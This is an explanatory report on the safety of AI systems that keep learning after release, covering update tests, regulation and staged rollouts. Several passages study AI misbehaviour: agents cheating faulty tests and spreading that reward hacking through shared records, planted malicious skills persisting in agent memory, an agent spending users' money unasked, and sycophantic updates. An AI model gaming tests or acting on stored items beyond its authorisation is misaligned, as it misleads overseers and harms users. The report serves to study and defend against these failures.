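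The working note is correct. When the system summarises the conversation, it drops the reason for the hurry, and the user later overpays for a holiday. When it turns several successful bookings into a skill, it drops the condition "for this user", and other customers get expensive tickets as well. In the last row, the system spends their money without asking. A filter for harmful text would flag nothing at any stage.

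Chen and colleagues therefore separate permission to store an item from permission to act on it. A search may show that a stored preference is relevant to a purchase, but that doesn't authorise the system to spend money. Before giving an item a broader role, the system should check that someone has authorised that role, that the item's original limits still hold, and that it has kept any evidence against the item and can trace the item to its source. The refund rule would fail this check because it is no longer limited to faulty goods.

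An item's origin also matters, because copies can remain after the original is removed. In Chen and colleagues' EVOMAL experiment, agents imitated eight planted malicious skills when writing their own. After the researchers removed the planted skills, agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax returned to normal at once, but an agent based on Qwen3 was still storing new skills with the malicious pattern in 68% of tasks at round five.

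### Spread from one agent to another

When agents share a record of their work, one agent can copy another's shortcut. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could report the fault, or submit a correct program and fail the test.

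When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

When agents saw a cheat marked as accepted in the shared record, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected helped only partly, since the record still showed other agents a method that passes the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated.

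Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the work carried a label. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held the final figure to 12%. In smaller teams, the same warning worked much less well if the record marked the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents cheating, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

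The evidence that the habit lasts is weaker. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The cheating seems to have depended mostly on having the example in view, so a permanent shared record could sustain it. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a shared memory or a training set would cause lasting misalignment.

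Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That result may not hold for other tasks or versions, since Vaid cites another experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Values could also spread through a shared memory. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Alex Mallen's argument that values which make an AI want long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way, because they give it a reason to shape later copies. Among Vaid's agents, a cheat could spread without any such motive because it passed the test.

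### Safeguards that learn from experience

Experience can also make agents safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, where they could rewrite the files holding their core instructions. The researchers then gave four models one agent's rewritten file and tested them with 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 53% to 33% for Qwen3-32B and from 23% to 13% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The other two models each resisted one more attack than before. The agents may have learned caution from the forum, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts were about safety.

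*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards that learn while the agent's main model stays fixed. After each task, the system updates its written safety rules, memories, skills and permissions. Less often, it retrains a guard, a smaller model that judges whether individual actions are safe. During every retraining, a KL penalty keeps the guard close to its original version.

The system was tested on 1,024 tasks in a fixed order, so that it could use only lessons from earlier tasks. The main model was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. SHE, the strongest competing system tested, also updates its written safeguards from experience.

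| Safeguards | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| SafeCoEvo without learning | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| SHE | 24.1% | 63.9% |
| SafeCoEvo, only the written safeguards learn | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| SafeCoEvo, both parts learn | 14.0% | 76.1% |

Most of the improvement from learning came from the written safeguards, which people can read and correct. The lessons also carried over to 300 new tasks with learning switched off, where 7.7% of outcomes were unsafe, compared with 29.2% for SHE. Retraining made the guard slightly worse at recognising safe behaviour. On one outside benchmark, it correctly cleared 88.4% of safe cases, down from 89.6%.

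Safety and usefulness may have improved together partly because of the choice of tasks. About 60% of the tasks came from a benchmark of attacks on agents, and an agent that resists an attempt to divert it is also more likely to finish its work. The two goals would conflict more often if the user wanted the harmful result.

SafeCoEvo also had an advantage over the refund agent, because the benchmark gave it feedback on safety as well as success after every task. A deployed agent seldom gets feedback on safety, and a customer who is pleased with an improper refund won't provide it.

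## Technical tests for an acceptable update

SafeCoEvo penalises its guard for moving away from its original version. A penalty only discourages change, so a large enough reward can still outweigh it. A developer deciding whether to release an update needs a limit. Researchers have proposed limits on how far the model may move, which values its weights may take, how much each safety metric may worsen, and how many individual cases may fail that previously passed.

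### A budget for distance

A distance budget caps the KL divergence between the reference model π_ref and the updated model π_new. The developer picks a set of prompts x and requires

average over x of KL( π_ref(·|x) ‖ π_new(·|x) ) ≤ B,

where B is the budget.

Measured divergence depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and an update cuts the refusal rate on those requests from 98% to 50% while changing nothing else. If responses are classed only as refusals or compliance, the divergence is about 0.6 on the dangerous requests but only 0.0006 averaged over all requests. Dangerous requests therefore need a separate divergence limit.

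A budget is the only test here that covers every behaviour on the chosen prompts, including behaviours nobody thought to measure. By Pinsker's inequality, the rate of any behaviour on those prompts can change by at most √(B/2). To guarantee a change of no more than 2 percentage points, B can be at most 0.0008. That is very strict, but a looser budget of 0.06 would guarantee only that no rate changes by more than about 17 points.

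For small updates, a developer can estimate the divergence from the weights. If δ is the list of changes to the weights, the divergence is approximately

½ δᵀFδ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, a table of how sensitive the model's answers are to each pair of weights. Elastic weight consolidation uses only the diagonal of this table. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show that this figure equals the loss of safe behaviour if the original model already behaved exactly as its developer wanted. Real models don't, so an update that corrects a fault also uses up some of the budget.

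Because the formula squares the change, small updates can add up quickly. Suppose an update δ uses 1% of the budget, and the developer makes ten such updates in the same direction. The weights have then moved by 10δ, and

½ (10δ)ᵀF(10δ) = 100 × ½ δᵀFδ,

which is the whole budget. A developer who added up ten separate readings of 1% would think that 90% was left. If the ten updates had gone in directions that don't interact under F, they would indeed have used only 10%.

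Real updates may be closer to the bad case than random changes to billions of weights would be. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) found that training on a new task tends to move the weights along the directions the old task is most sensitive to, whereas random changes caused hardly any forgetting. If successive updates keep moving the weights the same way along those few directions, the damage compounds.

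Batra, Karuturi and colleagues tested the formula on LLaMA-3-8B across 30 tasks in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, and its predictions accounted for 99.1% of the variation in the measured loss of alignment. But the full matrix is too large to store for a large model, since 8 billion weights would require 64 billion billion entries, so Springer and colleagues had to compress it heavily. Their score then separated most of the damaging training sets from the harmless ones when they retrained all the weights of two small models, but it did not clearly separate them when they used LoRA, a retraining method that many companies use.

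Springer and colleagues also warn against extrapolating from the first few steps of training. They prove that, under certain conditions, training that at first avoids the sensitive directions will curve towards them, and the loss will then grow at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At that rate, doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. It is unclear how often the conditions hold, because the experiments did not measure the curvature that drives this result, which takes too much computation to calculate. A developer can avoid the problem by measuring the divergence on the updated model's actual outputs.

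### A certified region of weights

A developer can also work out in advance which weights are safe and keep all later training among them. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a set a locally invariant domain. It is a connected region T that contains the current weights θ and satisfies

h(θ′) ≤ L for every θ′ in T,

where h is the expected failure rate on some property and L is the limit. L could be the reference model's failure rate plus the agreed margin.

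The region containing only the current weights meets this definition but allows no learning, so the method looks for the largest region it can certify:

1. Give every weight an interval around its current value, which makes the region a box with one side per weight.
2. Pass these intervals through the network to get the worst output that any weights in the box could produce for each test example. This costs at most four times as much as running the network normally.
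3. Widen the intervals as far as possible while the worst-case failure rate stays within the limit.
4. After each step of later training, move any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest edge. If a weight may lie between 0.30 and 0.50 and training sets it to 0.57, it becomes 0.50.

Step 4 is called projection. It works with any training data and any training method, so the guarantee also covers unforeseen updates. A company that released a model every few hours would not have to retest the certified property each time. Losses also can't build up over successive updates, because the box is fixed.

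The guarantee still depends on a sample of test examples. With 1,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the worst-case failure rate on the sample has to be about 4 percentage points below the limit, because the sample may understate the true rate.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried the method on standard image tests in which a network learns to recognise one pair of digits or objects after another. It usually kept old skills about as well as the uncertified methods, and it added a guaranteed minimum accuracy. On two digit-recognition tasks, it took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. They also certified classifiers for hate speech and for the sentiment of reviews. These classifiers used text representations from frozen large language models, and only one added layer was trainable.

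A certified box can leave little room to learn. In one digit experiment, a network confined to the largest box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used some data from that task to shape the box, but a developer often won't know what a system will have to learn next. Each additional property also shrinks the space, because the weights have to stay inside every box at once.

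The main weakness is scale, because the worst-case estimates become more pessimistic with every layer. In a deep network, this can freeze the early layers almost completely. The digit network had three layers, and none of these experiments certified a model that writes text.

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) applied the idea to reinforcement learning agents. In one test, they trained an agent to cross a four-by-four grid without falling into holes, retrained it on a grid with the holes elsewhere, and then returned it to the first grid to see what it had forgotten.

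| Retraining method | Dangerous positions where the agent chose a safe move | Journeys without an unsafe move |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 88% | 10% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% |
| Certified region | 100% | 100% |

All three agents mastered the new grid. The table also shows why a small loss in an average can matter, because unsafe choices in 12% of dangerous positions spoiled 90% of journeys.

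The proof requires a rule that labels every unsafe move in every position, which is easy to write for a small grid but impossible for all the requests a chatbot might receive. It also assumes that the agent always takes its top choice, whereas chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. A later version of the method, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment* by Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, also works on a simulated lunar lander, but that task is still very different from a language model's.

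### A non-inferiority test

For a large language model, the developer has to measure the updated system and decide whether the evidence is good enough. Drug trials face the same problem when a new treatment is cheaper or more convenient than the old one and only has to be not much worse. A non-inferiority test accepts an update if, for every safety measure,

upper confidence bound on [ h(updated) − h(reference) ] ≤ m,

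where m is the margin.

Suppose the margin m is 2 percentage points, and the updated model answers harmful requests 1 percentage point more often than the reference model did. If the confidence interval runs from −1 to 3 points, the update fails, because the true increase could be as large as 3 points. If a larger test narrows the interval to between 0.2 and 1.8 points, the update passes, even though the developer can now be fairly sure that the model has become slightly worse.

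A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof in an ordinary test for a difference. With too few prompts, an ordinary test tends to find no significant difference, so a careless developer releases the update, whereas the update usually doesn't pass a non-inferiority test.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) adapted the test to medical AI that keeps learning. Their version requires an update to be non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one, which rules out changes that improve nothing. For a system that detects blocked blood vessels in brain scans, the measures would be the share of blockages it catches and the share of healthy scans it clears.

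Reinforcement learning has a close relative called high-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015. They later extended it to Seldonian algorithms, which must satisfy

P( g(θ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α,

where g is any measure of unwanted behaviour that the user defines and α is the accepted chance of error. Setting g to h(updated) − h(reference) − m turns this into the non-inferiority requirement.

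*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the approach to language models. The algorithm trains a candidate model on one part of its data and uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on unsafe behaviour. If the bound is at or below zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and a service that learns after release would keep running its current version. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that guarantees of this kind are conservative because they protect against the worst outcomes.

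The guarantee applies to each approval decision separately, not to the whole series of decisions a learning system requires. If all 34 versions that Cursor could release in a week were just beyond the margin, a test with a 5% error rate would pass one or two of them. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such errors accumulate and can hide a gradual decline. One of the policies Feng and colleagues designed divides a fixed allowance for error among decisions to keep the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any 15 rounds.

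Reusing the same test prompts causes a different problem, because a developer who keeps choosing the updates that score well will gradually select updates that suit those prompts. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) cites a prompt-optimization method whose scores were 5 to 20 points higher on reused data than on new data. The paper recommends either drawing new test items for each decision or hiding the items and revealing only whether the update passed.

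### A limit on newly failing cases

An update can pass a non-inferiority test and still fail on cases the earlier model handled correctly. Suppose the earlier model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests. The updated model also refuses 950, but it answers 40 that the earlier model refused and refuses 40 that the earlier model answered. Comparing only the refusal rates would miss the 40 new failures.

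*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such cases negative flips and defines the negative flip rate over N cases as

NFR = (number of cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / N.

In this example, the rate is 4%. A developer who allows at most 1% would reject the update, even if it improved other results. Some researchers divide instead by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 40/950, or 4.2%.

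Negative flips are common even when a model improves overall. *MUSCLE* (2024) found rates above 60% in the worst of the language-model updates it examined, and more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Some of the high rates came from scoring summaries on a continuous scale, where even a tiny drop counts as a negative flip. Hamm and Zhang cite a more recent finding that edits accepted for raising an average score broke between 2.5% and 43% of the items the system had already solved. Developers also can't easily guess which cases to recheck, since *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal signal for which cases will get worse.

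Chance affects the number of negative flips. If a model refuses each of 1,000 harmful requests 98% of the time, running the same model twice will produce about 20 of them. The developer can subtract that background rate, send each request several times, or turn off the randomness in the model's answers.

A limit of zero flips is rarely practical for a long list. Even if each of 1,000 cases had an independent 0.1% chance of flipping, about 63% of updates would fail. Zero makes more sense for a short list of the worst cases, such as detailed requests for help with a pathogen. But a short list that never changes is easy to train on, deliberately or by accident, and the model may then refuse those exact requests while answering similar ones.

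### Why the reference has to stay fixed

All of these limits need a fixed reference. If each update is compared only with the previous version, small losses can each fall within the limit and still add up. If each update can lose one percentage point, a model that refused 98% of harmful requests could refuse only 68% after 30 updates. At one update every five hours, this would take just over six days.

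Hamm and Zhang prove that a rule which compares each category of behaviour only with the current version allows a loss of up to k times the tolerance after k updates. This is the worst case, since real updates will sometimes improve safety. If the rule compares with the starting version instead, the loss can never exceed the tolerance plus twice the largest measurement error, however many updates there are. With a tolerance of one point and measurements accurate to within one point, the limit is three points in total. In their simulations, one category lost 50 points when updates were compared only with the current version.

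Medical researchers had already identified the gradual decline that can build up over a series of acceptable changes, which they called "bio-creep". Feng and colleagues simulated a developer whose updates each made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between the two. Every pair of updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When each update was compared only with the last approved version and could be up to 5 points worse, both measures fell well below their starting levels. Policies that compared each update with all previously approved versions kept the decline under control.

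Testing only the latest version can also miss a temporary loss. Hamm and Zhang had a language model repeatedly edit a prompt for reasoning tasks. When the rule for accepting edits checked only the average score, some category of task got substantially worse at some point in 13 of 30 runs, while the average rose. None of these losses was visible in the last version, but people using a live service would have been exposed to the versions in between. With a fixed comparison for every category, there were no such losses in 30 runs.

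A fixed reference also makes slow drift easier to detect, because forty losses of 0.05 points add up to a 2-point loss, which a test of ordinary size can find.

Comparing an update only with the starting version doesn't protect later improvements. If one update raises the refusal rate from 90% to 98%, the next could lower it to 89% and still pass a test that allows a one-point drop. This policy did worst in another simulation by Feng and colleagues, where proposed models improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved. Hamm and Zhang address the problem by comparing each category with the best level that any released version has reached.

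That rule may also stall learning. If a version whose true refusal rate on harmful requests is 98% happens to score 99.5%, later versions have to come close to a lucky result. The best refusal rate and the best over-refusal rate may also come from different versions, and matching both may be impossible. A reasonable compromise is to reject any update that does worse than the starting level and to investigate any that does worse than the best level.

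Developers will sometimes need a new reference, such as after deliberately changing what the system should refuse. But each replacement resets the allowed loss. Ten replacements with a three-point limit each would again permit a loss of 30 points, so the developer should keep the original model and also report the total change from it.

### Bounded and readable updates

Some ways of learning are much easier to test than others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can take a system arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators examined. It also distinguishes readable updates, such as notes in plain English, from opaque ones, such as most changes to weights. Both distinctions are matters of degree.

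| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | A form that stores only a user's time zone and preferred coding style | Weight changes confined to a certified region |
| Unbounded | A library of written skills that grows for years | Daily retraining with no fixed reference |

If a bound keeps a system close to the tested version, most of what the testers found still holds. Readable updates let people find a fault before it causes harm. A filter can check what the system has kept, as well as what it was shown.

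Storing what an agent learns as text isn't a sufficient safeguard, so the developer still has to test how the system behaves with its notes loaded. The strategies that weakened SE-Agent's refusals were in ordinary language. Limiting the length of a file is only a weak protection, because one sentence can change how an agent treats every customer. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent could pass on everything it has learned without access to its weights.

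The essay expresses hope that companies won't publicly release systems with unbounded, opaque updates, and suggests that bounded, readable learning may be enough for most office work. But it says the hardest research, in mathematics or cancer for example, might require unbounded changes to weights, in which case competition could push companies to release such systems anyway. Companies could instead run the learning system internally and release frozen snapshots only as fast as evaluators can test them.

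### Properties nobody wrote down

All these tests protect only the properties that someone thought to list. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and setting a strict margin on every existing measure would not have added one. Certified regions have the same limitation because the proof covers only the stated property.

The objection weakens some tests more than others. The table shows how three of these tests would treat four invented changes in CodeBot if the developer had listed only refusals.

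| Change | Distance budget | Non-inferiority test on refusals | Limit on newly failing refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new greeting | Uses some of the budget | Passes | Passes |
| 40 refusals lost and 40 others gained | Uses some of the budget | Passes | Fails |
| Flattery on the test prompts | Uses some of the budget | Passes | Passes |
| Harmful answers after a phrase that no test prompt contains | May use none | Passes | Passes |

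Of the three tests, only the distance budget registers the flattery, but it can't distinguish flattery from a new greeting. A developer could use it to decide when to read a sample of the changed answers, and use the other tests to decide whether to accept the update. No test in the table reliably catches the last change, because no test prompt triggers it.

Monitoring in use can catch some of the remaining problems, such as the needless questions that Jackson and colleagues found Composer asking. A developer who finds a new problem this way can add a test for it. If the reference model and the intermediate versions are still on file, the developer can run the test on all of them to find the update that introduced the problem and see what else changed with it. This works only for problems that somebody notices, and by then the system may have been giving bad answers for months.

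## Rules for approving changes after release

A developer that tests its own updates chooses the limits and judges the results. Where a faulty product could injure people or cause them to lose a job, the law often requires a further check before sale. Regulators can't repeat that check for every update to a system that changes each week, so they need a rule for which changes require a new check.

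### Changes agreed in advance

Many medical devices need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a company can sell them, and some later changes need permission too. A program that reads scans could improve every few months as it learns from new patients, and applying again each time would be slow. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can instead include a plan for future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

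The plan has three parts, which the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) summarises from an earlier draft:

- The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and the reason for it.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, including criteria fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

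The compliance company RegDesk describes another draft that also requires the manufacturer to disclose whether software will make the changes automatically or people will review them.

Suppose a company sells a program that finds blocked blood vessels in brain scans. It plans to retrain the program every three months on scans from hospitals that have recently started using it. Under the protocol, the share of blockages that each new version catches must be no more than one percentage point below the authorised version's in every age group. A version that misses two percentage points more among patients over 80 fails, and the hospitals keep the old one. Extending the program to find tumours as well would fall outside the plan. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for such decisions, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

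A manufacturer can't get open-ended permission for its system to change as it learns. In a 2024 draft for devices in general, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA asked for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". But small losses could add up under an approved plan if the plan's protocol compared each version with the previous one instead of the authorised one.

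This approach suits a product with one narrow job. The maker of a general chatbot can't predict what millions of users will teach it, but could list in advance the ways the chatbot may change, such as monthly retraining on programmers' corrections, and set the tests for each.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in products. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements for risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. A "substantial modification" legally makes it a new system, which needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the definition as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either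 affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Under *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must have assessed those changes.

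This resembles the FDA's plan, but often there is no outside reviewer. Under Article 43, providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and education. A provider can therefore write and approve its own allowance for learning, although national authorities can enforce the rules later. Schnurr points out that providers have a strategic choice, because a broad initial assessment means fewer reassessments.

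Schnurr illustrates the definition with a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. That is probably a substantial modification. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

- using the system for every job the company advertises
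- retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications
- lowering the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist
- replacing the general-purpose model inside it with a newer one

The retraining case shows how drift could go unnoticed. Suppose each monthly retraining lowers the share of qualified women on the shortlist by 0.3 percentage points. No single month's change looks substantial, but after two years the loss is 7.2 points. In Schnurr's reading, the learning allowance would not cover a loss beyond the limits of the original risk assessment. However, someone has to add up the monthly changes to notice such a loss. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial change, and weigh the extra work this would cause.

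An update that is harmless in one system can also cause harm in another that uses its output. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's surgical risk and another to monitor patients on the ward after surgery. The ward system raises the alarm sooner for patients the first system rated high-risk. The first system's vendor then releases a planned update that makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system was tested on ratings that followed a different pattern, so it may now give worse warnings even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification, so the rule may not require anyone to reassess the two together.

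### Feedback loops and the new dates

A learning system's decisions can also distort the data it later learns from. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects people with career breaks and later retrains on the records of people the company hired. Few of them will have had career breaks, so the new data will seem to confirm the mistake.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of feedback loops from "possibly biased outputs" or reduce it "as far as possible", and to mitigate any loops that occur. It sets no numerical limit. Because it concerns biased outputs, it fits the hiring example better than a chatbot that learns to flatter, and most chatbots aren't high-risk systems. The robustness guideline from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a section on learning systems that covers types of degradation and plans for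 dealing with them.

These requirements do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It did not change the learning allowance or the rule on feedback loops.

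Under the Omnibus, the rules will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if it later undergoes "significant changes" in its design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A provider could argue that retraining a system's weights does not change its design. If regulators accepted that argument, a system released in November 2027 could learn for years without ever having a conformity assessment.

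### General-purpose models

Models such as those behind ChatGPT do not go through an initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to compare an update with. The AI Act has separate rules for these models, and developers can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, as the research centre CSET explains. The Commission's powers to demand information or recall a model began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

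The code's chapter on safety and security requires a developer to report why a model's severe risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if something materially undermines that reasoning, such as further training or new tools that materially change what the model can do or tends to do. For its most capable models, the developer must generally update the report at least every six months. This six-month rule could catch small changes that add up, provided the developer compares the current model with the one in the first report. The draft *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, turns the code into a sample company policy with a section on updating reports.

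California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers largely decide what counts as a substantial modification, but large developers must publish how they decide. Outsiders can therefore check whether a company considers a model's total change since the last report or only the size of each update.

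SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, objects that the computing used in training becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities once the model can gain new ones in use. The law counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards the total, which helps with large additions, but a dangerous change can require very little computing. In 2023 experiments by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, ten harmful examples were enough to weaken refusals.

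Some early company frameworks directly addressed the accumulation of changes. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a new full assessment once a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold in risky areas, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents. The triggers were better suited to dangerous capabilities, which developers expected to grow with computing power and training, than to refusals, which a model can lose in an afternoon of fine-tuning.

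| Rule | What triggers a new review | Who decides whether it applies | What would catch a slow decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | A change outside the plan | The manufacturer, under a plan the FDA has reviewed | A protocol that compares every version with the authorised one |
| EU rule for high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | The provider, subject to later enforcement | A periodic check on the total effect of small updates |
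| EU code of practice | A material change to the case for accepting the risks, or six months | The developer | Six-monthly tests against the first reported version |
| SB 53 | A "substantially modified version" | The developer, by published criteria | Criteria that count all change since the last report |
| Early company frameworks | Growth in computing power, or months of fine-tuning | The company | Safety tests after each update, however small |

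### Releasing an update in stages

Legal triggers determine when a company must repeat a formal review. How far a bad update spreads depends more on the company's everyday release process, which could work like this:

1. Run regression tests, which check that the new version still handles cases the earlier one handled correctly. Stop if it exceeds a limit.
2. Give the update to a small group, such as a few business customers or a random 1% of users.
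3. Compare this group's results with everyone else's, including on safety measures that the training does not reward.
4. Release the update to more people in steps, and keep the old version ready to run.
5. If an alarm sounds, restore the old version, find the cause and repeat the safety evaluation before trying again.

Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and gives an update to 1% of users. If the update doubles the share of conversations with a false booking confirmation from 1% to 2%, reviewers who check that group's 10,000 conversations will find about 200 cases in a day instead of 100, which is a clear signal. A doubling of dangerous answers from 1 in 10,000 would not stand out in a group this size, but the small group still limits the harm to about two dangerous answers that day, compared with about 200 in a full release.

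Releasing a change in stages takes time, and a company that releases new weights every five hours, as Cursor has done, has little time for it. A staged release also catches only the problems that somebody measures, which is why OpenAI's small-group trial did not stop the flattering version of GPT-4o.

The AI Act could complicate such trials. It exempts testing before release, but not testing "in real-world conditions". Schnurr explains that trying an updated high-risk system on some of its existing users could count as deploying a modified system, which might require a new assessment. The Act allows real-world tests of high-risk systems under rules that require a registered plan and the informed consent of the people involved, but it has no equivalent for general-purpose models. Treating every small trial as a full release would give companies less reason to run one, while exempting all trials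 could let a company avoid the rules by calling a long-running service a test.

An update log makes it easier to trace a fault. The log should record each update's starting version, the data behind the change, the test results, who approved the update and who receives it. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend versioned, tamper-evident logs for AI agents, along with ways to undo an action or a change.

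A company that has kept every version can find where a lasting fault began without testing them all. It can test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the cause, and repeat. For a week of 34 releases, this takes at most six tests.

A rollback has to cover stored memories and skills as well as weights. If the faulty version wrote 10,000 notes before the company withdrew it, the restored version will read them. The log should therefore record which version wrote each note, so that the company can remove or recheck the faulty version's notes.

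### Drift limits, expiry dates and continuous certification

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that evaluations of learning systems should expire. Rules would limit how far a system may move from its evaluated state and require an automatic re-evaluation if it passes that limit. Evaluators would also state how long their findings should remain valid. The most ambitious proposal is continuous certification, in which regulators see a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. None of these proposals is fully developed.

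A legal cap on KL divergence would have the same weaknesses as a developer's own distance budget, so regulators would do better to base the limit on the failure rate for each safety property.

An evaluation's expiry date should depend on the number of updates as well as the time elapsed. Suppose the limit for a safety property is a loss of 2 percentage points, and evaluators expect each update to reduce it by at most 0.05 points. A system with ten updates a week could reach the limit in four weeks, and one with 34 in just over eight days. However, past updates are an imperfect guide to later ones because safety can collapse suddenly, as it did in the refund experiment by Shao and colleagues. An evaluation should therefore also expire as soon as a monitor raises an alarm.

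Continuous certification could combine these ideas. A developer would run a regulator's hidden tests on every version and report the results, along with those from its live monitors. The certificate would lapse if any safety measure exceeded its limit or a report was late. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that auditors would need continuing access to the system's training data, updates and current weights, which is very different from a single audit before release.

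### Cost, privacy and liability

Testing every copy of a personalised system would be expensive. Detecting a fall in refusals from 98% to 96% takes 1,140 prompts per version, so checking 10,000 customers' copies for this one property would take 11.4 million replies, and the developer would have to repeat the tests as the copies learned. Testing 300 copies chosen at random would take 342,000 replies and would show roughly whether more than one copy in a hundred had drifted that far, but most of the bad copies would stay in use.

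New reviews also delay improvements, including safety repairs. Schnurr warns that if regulators define substantial modification too broadly, companies may avoid improving their systems for fear of new obligations. The rules could let a developer restore an approved version or tighten a safeguard immediately and complete the paperwork afterwards. Even a tighter safeguard needs testing, because it could block harmless requests that people depend on.

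Wilf-Townsend warns that when each user has a separate copy, continuously monitoring those copies could reveal a great deal about the users. To protect privacy, a regulator could ask each copy a fixed set of questions and collect only the scores. But in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model treated persuadable users badly while its results on standard tests stayed the same. Finding that kind of harm requires something closer to the user's real conversations. And if a copy learns on someone's own computer, the developer may not be able to monitor it at all.

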